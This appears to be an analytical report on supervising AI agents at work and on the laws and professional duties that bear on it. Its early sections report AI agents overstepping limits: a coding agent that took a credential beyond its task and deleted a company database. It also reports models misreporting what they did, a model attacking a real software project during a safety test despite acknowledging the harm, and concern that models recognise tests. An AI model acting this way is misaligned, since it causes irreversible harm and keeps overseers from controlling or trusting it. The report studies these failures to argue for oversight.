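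Most of the supervision at PocketOS was set up in advance. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his company's project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive actions. The one rule on destruction that the agent later quoted was narrower, banning irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Its wording didn't cover deleting storage at Railway, though its purpose did. Cursor also advertised guardrails against actions that could destroy live systems, but they didn't stop the deletion. Nobody had to approve it, and a person watching the screen could hardly have read the command and reacted in nine seconds. Only an approval step or a built-in delay would have left time to intervene.

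When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. This caution is fair, because research cited by Mitchell and colleagues shows that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A language model can write a convincing apology whatever caused its mistake. The command the agent ran is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on what it did.

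If the agent really made that guess, it guessed wrong, so part of the failure was incompetence. But even if the guess had been right, the agent would still have taken a credential meant for another job and deleted storage that nobody had told it to touch. PocketOS would have lost some test data and might never have investigated how.

Landymore mentions comparable episodes involving a coding agent from Replit, an internal tool at Amazon Web Services and an agent at Meta, which show that PocketOS was not an isolated case. We can't estimate how often such episodes happen from these reports, because the news doesn't cover agents when they work without problems.

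### Persistence and permission

OpenAI found similar faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it designed to handle more complex tasks without human help. In late September, it dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had not done well enough in alignment tests, which check whether an AI does what people want it to do.

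Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model.

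Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", or slackening when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that the second argument for supervision is separate from the first. Persistence should raise an agent's success rate, but it can also lead the agent to continue when it should stop and ask. At PocketOS, too, the trouble began when the agent met an obstacle and found a way round it.

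The press accounts give no failure rates for Astra, so it's hard to judge how far below the standard it fell. The decision is also weak reassurance about other models, because if Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, the predecessor presumably deceived people sometimes too. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model acting on aims that its developers and users don't share. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

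METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

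The review was fairly light. It was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, though it cut nothing. Reviewers working under those terms have more reason to soften criticism than to exaggerate it, so their criticism deserves some weight.

A low risk of catastrophe is compatible with frequent lesser harms, such as the loss of a customer database. The reasoning still matters to an ordinary employer. According to the argument from reliability, better agents need less checking. But if agents are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, better agents need more checking, because one that oversteps can do more harm before anyone notices. Anthropic lists two related worries among its report's limitations: models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and models may recognise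 tests more often than the company believes. If models do recognise tests that often, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour at work.

### What restrains an employee

People also overstep their instructions, cheat and engage in reward hacking. In the years before 2016, thousands of employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because the bank pressed them to meet sales targets. Employers still let most of their staff work without constant supervision, so a few lapses by agents aren't enough to show that they need closer supervision than people do.

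No worker is perfectly dependable. An employer needs one who is dependable enough given the other pressures that keep the worker in line, and employees face many of these. A database administrator who wiped a client's records without permission could lose her salary and her references. If she lied about it, she might face a lawsuit. Her colleagues would remember, and she would have to live with what she had done. She can foresee these consequences, so they influence her before she acts.

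Hardly any of what deters a human employee applies to an agent, which has no wages or next job to worry about. The employer can switch it off and the provider can retrain the model, but there is little reason to expect that prospect to deter an agent as dismissal deters a person. Many agents also begin each session with no memory of the last, so they lose what they learned unless someone writes it into their instructions. Crane and his customers bore the losses at PocketOS.

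An agent's main internal restraint is its training, which resembles a conscience more than a fear of punishment, and it can fail. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model tried, unsuccessfully, to get harmful code accepted into a real software project outside the test. It continued even when told that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and it often acknowledged that its actions could do harm.

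This was a hacking test run without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases, so an office agent is in a very different position. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Acknowledging the harm didn't reliably stop the model, which is worrying for an employer.

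Abdelwahab similarly writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. This is generous to people, who often hide their mistakes, and Railway had an interest in directing attention to the agent, but the description of agents fits how Mythos 5 behaved.

In other respects agents are easier to hold to account. They have no debts or grudges, and they leave unusually full records, which can be searched on a scale no employer could match with its staff's working notes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found four incidents, all of which it already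 knew about, and nothing else as severe. In all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

Even so, Anthropic found one of the four, from January, only in August, because an earlier, quicker search had missed the relevant transcripts, and records help only once someone looks at them. The risk of losing money or reputation normally restrains an employee. With an agent, that risk falls on the companies that build and use it, and they have to supervise the agent because it won't share their concern.

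### Copies that fail together

Employers also benefit from the differences between employees. If one bookkeeper misreads a rule, another may well notice. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that govern how the model behaves, so a second copy may misread the rule in the same way.

The effect on checking can be large. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of all errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same things. The share of errors that gets past both is

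p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of problems and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. At a correlation of 1 they miss 10%, the same as one checker alone.

Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos 5 case offers some evidence that copies of a model behave alike. Kumari reports that the company replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time under similar conditions. The tendency therefore came largely from the model rather than from chance in a single run.

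The replays probably overstate how similarly copies would behave at work. Every replay began from the same point with the same history, whereas agents in different teams have different instructions and messages. About one replay in six also had the opposite outcome. Different models aren't fully independent either, since the institute found that other models also made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests. The Wells Fargo employees were separate people, but they failed together because they shared a sales target. Copies of a model can share a target as well as their weights, and agents that work together may also learn to cheat from one another.

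Correlation makes failures happen together, without changing their average number. Suppose a firm runs 50 copies of an agent, each with a 2% chance of mishandling some new kind of request. If the failures are independent, about one copy gets it wrong, and its result stands out against the other 49. If the copies always fail together, nothing goes wrong 98% of the time, and 2% of the time all 50 make the same mistake, so none of them looks odd. The firm could go a long time without trouble and wrongly conclude that it had 50 separate good records.

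Shared weights do let a provider correct a fault in every copy at once, whereas Wells Fargo had thousands of people to retrain or replace. But a bad update also reaches every team just as quickly.

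## What the law requires of those who use agents at work

The arguments from reliability and honesty weaken as agents improve. The legal argument doesn't, because it starts from who can owe a duty, not from how well the work is done:

1. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty, be sued or pay damages.
2. Duties and liability for its actions therefore fall on people and firms.
3. People and firms can meet those duties only if they keep some control over the agent.
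4. So they must supervise it.

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so the first two steps are fairly safe. The third step is weak, because a firm can have a duty to pay for harm without having a duty to prevent it. The firm could let an agent run unwatched, pay the claims and insure against the large ones.

A firm that cares only about money will employ a reviewer only if she costs less than the claims she prevents. If she costs more, liability gives such a firm no reason to supervise, but an express legal duty to supervise would still apply.

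Liability also depends on victims making claims. A rejected job applicant seldom learns that software misread her CV, so the firm rarely has to count the harm as a cost. This is a good reason for legislators to impose express duties in some kinds of work, as the European Union has done.

### Which uses of agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known explicit duty to oversee AI. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

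The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that matter to offices. Its employment entry covers recruitment, including systems that "analyse and filter job applications" (as quoted by Ropes & Gray). It also covers making decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work, allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance.

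The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk, even if recruiters may override it. It also classifies as high-risk a system that assigns a law firm's cases according to how quickly associates answer email. Systems that only schedule interviews or only acknowledge applications are exempt because they perform a "narrow procedural task". The research manager's correspondence agent is therefore outside the oversight rules while it books meetings, but it becomes high-risk if she tells it to screen out weak candidates for a research post. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a user's.

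Keeping a person involved doesn't get a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that classification depends on what a system is for, and that human oversight is a requirement that follows from being high-risk. A firm also can't avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents, with one to read CVs, one to score them and one to write the emails. The Commission would assess linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. The guidelines are still a draft, but it is hard to see how the Act could work if firms could avoid its requirements just by dividing up the work.

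Most office agents fall outside these rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by what they do and which laws apply to them. Recruitment agents are high-risk, but agents that write code, answer customers or draft sales messages generally are not, although people may have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act would not have required human oversight of the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

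### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do, and the table applies them to an agent that screens job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With a screening agent |
| --- | --- |
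| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the agent handles career breaks badly, and notices if rejections jump |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Knows that seeing a score first may colour her own reading of a CV |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can tell a weak candidate's low score from one caused by an unreadable file |
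| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halts a run without losing track of who has had a reply |

The Act requires the overseer to have these powers, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires people to approve each output in only one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border work. The drafters evidently chose not to require such approval for hiring.

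Baum and colleagues say that setting an agent's limits beforehand arguably counts as oversight under Article 14. Such limits can be part of oversight, since the Act ties the required measures to a system's risks and autonomy. But they are unlikely to be enough alone, because the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system during use and stop it. An employer whose agent rejects applicants at 3 a.m. with nobody on duty would have trouble showing that anyone could have overseen or stopped it.

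Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Because this conclusion depends largely on whether changes can be traced, a firm that fixes the model version, records every change to the agent's instructions and repeats its tests after each one has a better case than a firm that lets the agent rewrite its own memory.

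The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, and a firm that uses one to help make decisions about applicants must tell them.

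Authority may be the hardest of these for an employer to provide. A junior recruiter who is technically able to reverse a rejection has little practical power to do so if she must clear 400 applications by noon. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a July 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical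 devices.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators fixed the dates without tying them to publication of the standards, so firms should not count on another delay. The same article describes a large exception for high-risk systems already in use before the deadline. The Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. An employer could in principle install a screening agent in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years.

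In practice, few firms would want to freeze an agent, because agents improve so fast that one frozen in 2027 would soon be outdated. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, so the exception will probably protect older scoring software for longer than it protects agents.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI at work. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, a duty that is easier to meet and harder to enforce.

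### Decisions that a person must take

Data protection law already restricts what an agent may decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

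The ban has three exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

European data protection authorities still treat a decision as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on whatever the software proposes. Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged the drivers for fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

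In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that only ranks job applicants may be making an automated decision if recruiters nearly always follow its ranking.

Article 22 may soon become less strict. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

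The strictest rules are in the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Platforms must also employ enough staff to oversee their automated systems, give those staff the power to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for using it. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems affect workers. Article 11 lets a worker ask for a review of certain decisions, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

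The European Commission gives the example of a tutoring platform that automatically suspends any tutor whose score stays below four out of five for three weeks. The platform could keep that arrangement under the AI Act after December 2027, with proper oversight, but the directive requires a person to make the suspension decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a tutor generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform.

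### When an agent's act counts as the firm's

Outside these express duties, the law mostly concerns who pays. The vocabulary of agency law causes confusion here, because an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

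A tool can still commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that automated systems can form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what they did. A firm therefore can't get out of a bad contract by showing that nobody was checking the system.

In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test worked because the program did exactly what he had written. It would work much less well for an AI agent that chooses its own steps, because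 it may make a deal that nobody foresaw.

A commentary in the National Law Review asks whether an agent with a company email address and signature could commit an employer to a particular period of leave. It may well be able to, because courts generally hold a firm to promises that its own conduct led someone to reasonably rely on, and the firm chose the address and signature. The commentary also says that the employee who deployed an agent is responsible for its mistakes. That can be true for discipline inside the company, but an outsider with a claim will usually pursue the company, and no internal policy can redirect that claim to the employee.

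In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, which was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

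The decision binds no other court, and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than an agent. But the tribunal's reasoning is ordinary negligence law and would apply to agents too. Negligence law doesn't specifically require supervision, but supervision can help a company avoid liability. If Air Canada had regularly checked the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, it might have caught the error. Even if it had missed the error, the checks would have been evidence that it took care.

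Negligence law can leave the victim of an AI agent's mistake worse off than if a human employee had made it. An employer is liable for a clerk's careless error at work even if the employer was not careless. If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, the victim may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it. A firm that supervises carefully can then avoid liability even when the agent does harm. This gives firms a strong motive to supervise, but the victim may get no compensation.

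### Mobley v. Workday and AB 316

The firm that supplies the software may also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring software of Workday, an American company, and was rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, though it was not the employer for any of the jobs.

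In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims against Workday to go ahead. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the judge held that the company, as distinct from its software, could be one if employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

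Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A firm can still raise other defences, such as that its agent didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

AB 316 therefore removes a possible incentive to leave agents unsupervised, though it does not create a duty to supervise them. Without such a rule, a firm might have hoped to reduce its liability by exercising less control over an agent.

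The EU is also changing its liability rules, but mainly for producers. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, without proving that the producer was careless. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so it will do little to help a rejected job applicant.

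### American rules on automated hiring

No general federal law in the United States requires a person to supervise hiring software. Several states and New York City regulate it, mostly by requiring notice and audits and by banning discrimination.

| Rule | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit; notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
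| California civil rights regulations | No discriminatory automated systems; records kept for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to workers and applicants | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | No AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, and in some cases a way to opt out, for decisions made without real human involvement | Duties start in January 2027 |
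| Colorado, replacement for its 2024 AI Act | Notice, and a chance of human review after an adverse decision | Starts in January 2027 |

The rules already in force let employers use an unsupervised agent, provided it doesn't discriminate and they complete the paperwork. The two that start in January come closer to the European approach. California's privacy rules count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer with such a reviewer is exempt from those rules, which gives employers a reason to provide the real supervision that the EU would require.

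### An overnight round of rejections

Suppose a company with offices in Dublin and Chicago has one post open in each city and 400 applications for each. At midnight, nine hours before the recruiters arrive, an agent scores the applications, keeps 80 for each post and emails rejections to the other 320.

The Dublin office probably breaks the GDPR the same night, because nobody took part in the decisions and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The company could claim that automation was necessary, an argument the data protection authorities accept for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is weak for 400 applications, because one person spending three minutes on each CV could read them all in 20 hours. Relying on consent is also weak, since an applicant can hardly refuse it freely.

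The simplest remedy is to hold the emails until morning, so that none goes out without the recruiter's approval. But if she approves all 320 in ten minutes, she spends less than two seconds on each, and a court would be unlikely to call that a human decision. A serious review, at 90 seconds each, takes eight hours. The company still benefits from the agent, which has sorted the applications and given reasons she can check, but less than it would without the review.

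From December 2027, unless the old-system exception applies, the AI Act will also require the company to name a competent overseer, keep logs, inform applicants and be able to stop the run. Faegre Drinker notes that an American or British company may come under the Act if it uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU.

In Chicago, the company has to tell applicants that it uses AI, but nobody has to read a rejection before it goes out. The company's risk comes from the outcome of the agent's screening. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the agent keeps 48 of the men (24%) and 32 of the women (16%). Women then succeed two-thirds as often as men. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths suggests discrimination. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

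No single rejection would reveal the gap, but someone who counted the rejections before the emails went out would see it in seconds. If a rejected woman sues, the company can't defend itself by showing that it supervised the agent carefully, because a claim based on discriminatory effect doesn't depend on carelessness. It would have to show that the agent's criteria were job-related and necessary. Supervision helps the company here mainly by preventing the harm.

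In Chicago, the company could decide that lawsuits are rare and insure against them. In Dublin, paying compensation wouldn't make the practice lawful, and a regulator could order the company to stop and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Making the agent a legal person

The argument starts from the fact that agents aren't legal persons, which legislators could try to change. The law already grants personhood to some non-human entities, above all companies, because it is useful for them to own property and be sued. In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and suggested that insurance might cover its liabilities. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission never proposed one, and Idaho and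 Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood.

Registering an agent as a legal person with its own fund could help the people it harms. Several firms may contribute to one agent's mistake, including the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the employer that gave it access. A victim can't easily find out which was at fault, but she could claim against the fund and leave the firms to settle liability among themselves.

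But the owner would decide how much to put in the fund. If an agent with €50,000 in its fund causes €300,000 of harm, the victim is €250,000 short, and the owner, who can lose only €50,000, has less reason to prevent the harm than before. Legislators could require a larger fund, which would amount to compulsory insurance, or make owners pay the rest, which would return liability to them.

Companies are also a poor precedent for doing without supervision, because a company can act only through people, and its directors owe legal duties in how they run it. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Making an agent a legal person also wouldn't satisfy the duties that expressly require a human. Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", which means humans, and the Platform Work Directive requires a decision by a human being.

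### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is a more serious alternative because it addresses the weak step in the legal argument. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims get paid whoever was at fault. An insurer of AI agents would see claims from thousands of firms and could learn which kinds of supervision reduce them. It could charge more to a firm that lets its agent reject applicants without human review, and nothing extra for unsupervised scheduling. A legislator who writes one rule for all employers lacks this information and can't revise the rule every year.

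Used this way, insurance would leave much supervision in place, because insurers would require it as a condition of cover or charge lower premiums to those who supervise. Insurance would replace supervision only where checking costs more than the harm it prevents.

Insurers may not want to cover agents, however. Insurance works by pooling losses that don't all happen at once, but copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, there is a 99% chance that the total will stay below about $18 million. If every firm uses the same model and all the copies fail together, there is a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The risk from real agents lies somewhere between these cases, but an insurer has to hold reserves for the bad year. In January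 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover.

Money is also a poor remedy for some of the harm. An applicant who never learns why she was rejected makes no claim, so the premium doesn't reflect her loss. One who does claim might receive compensation years later, but she wanted someone to read her CV. Where the employer is allowed to automate the decision, Article 22 lets her ask for that.

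## Due diligence in law, medicine, auditing and engineering

Insurance can pay for an agent's mistakes, but it can't restore a lawyer's licence. People in licensed professions therefore have a reason to supervise agents that doesn't depend on who pays for the harm:

1. A licensed professional vouches for certain work by signing a court filing, a prescription, an audit report or a set of drawings.
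2. She may vouch only for what she has adequately checked.
3. She can't pass that duty to an assistant, human or machine.
4. So she must check an agent's work before she puts her name to it.

This kind of checking is called due diligence. The argument covers only a small part of office work, because tasks such as booking meetings don't require a licence. Within that part, the first and third steps are fairly secure. It is harder to say what "adequately" means, because professionals have never checked everything they rely on.

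### What lawyers owe when they use agents

In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied its model rules, which most states follow in some form, to generative AI. A lawyer must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, protect her clients' confidential information, and see that the people she supervises do the same. She must also verify the tool's output, though how closely depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

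State authorities have mostly applied existing duties to AI. The Alabama State Bar concluded in Formal Opinion 2026-01 that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers. Under the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), a lawyer may face discipline for a violation that results from technology she used only indirectly.

Opinion 512 contains little about agents. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the state's bar to consider them, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar approved in May 2026, a lawyer must supervise an agent more closely the more it can do alone. She may not let it file documents, communicate with a court or make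 representations for her. She may not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. She must also reassess the agent periodically, including when she gives it a new kind of legal task.

These limits would affect even a simple agent that handles a law firm's correspondence. It could book a client's appointment. But if the client asked whether a reply to the court was due on Thursday or Friday, the answer would arguably be legal advice, which the agent could give only with a lawyer's supervision and review.

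The rules for supervising human assistants don't fit software neatly. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) describes an opinion on agents that interview prospective clients. Oregon's bar applied the rule on non-lawyer assistance, but treated the agent's supplier as the assistant that the lawyer must supervise. This makes some sense because the supplier can accept instructions and be held responsible for ignoring them. But a lawyer who questioned only the supplier would not find out if the agent had promised a caller that she would win her case. California's bar avoids this problem by making supervision of "technological agents" part of the lawyer's own duty of competence.

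California has also passed a statute, SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) explains that it forbids attorneys to delegate the practice of law to generative AI but doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law". Its rule on citations is much clearer. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation, whether it came from an AI system, a junior colleague or an old brief. On Mondaq's reading, she can't rely on someone else's check.

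### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two cases in which lawyers relied on someone else's research. In one, a homeless man was seeking temporary accommodation from his local council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, drafted grounds citing five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor couldn't find them and asked for copies. Forey never produced any, and the reply she drafted for the law centre representing the man dismissed the matter as "cosmetic errors".

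Forey denied using generative AI to prepare the document. The court thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. It referred her to her regulator but did not begin contempt proceedings, partly because of unanswered questions about how she had been supervised. She said nobody had checked any of her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed this. The law centre had not routinely checked barristers' citations. A judge had earlier ordered Forey and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

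In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. He did his own legal research, using public AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and many of the others didn't contain the quotations attributed to them. One invented decision was supposedly by the judge hearing the application. A barrister had seen the material and advised against the application, but apparently hadn't pointed out the false citations.

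The High Court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before using it professionally. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on AI research done by someone else, just as it would if she relied on a trainee's work. The judges rejected a suggestion that asking the tool to admit uncertainty would materially reduce the risk. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would in future ask whether they had done so.

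The decision is good evidence for the third step of the argument, since neither "the client found it" nor "counsel drafted it" excused the solicitors. It gives less guidance on how much checking is enough for work that can't be compared with an authoritative source, such as advice on whether to settle.

### The number of cases with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 recorded so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks the problem is small compared with the amount of litigation.

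The figures depend on what courts noticed, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Lawyers also use AI much more than they did in 2023, so the recent fall suggests a larger fall in errors per filing, unless courts have become worse at spotting them.

*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Lawyers' error rate can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no mistakes.

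Invented cases are also the easiest falsehoods to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict, a legal documents company. About 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations, and 26% misdescribed real cases. A program can find the first two kinds by searching court records for the case or the quoted words, and Hicks describes free tools for checking AI's work this way. Someone who understands the law usually has to read the judgment to find the third kind. Misdescribed cases probably make up more than 26% of all errors, since many go unnoticed.

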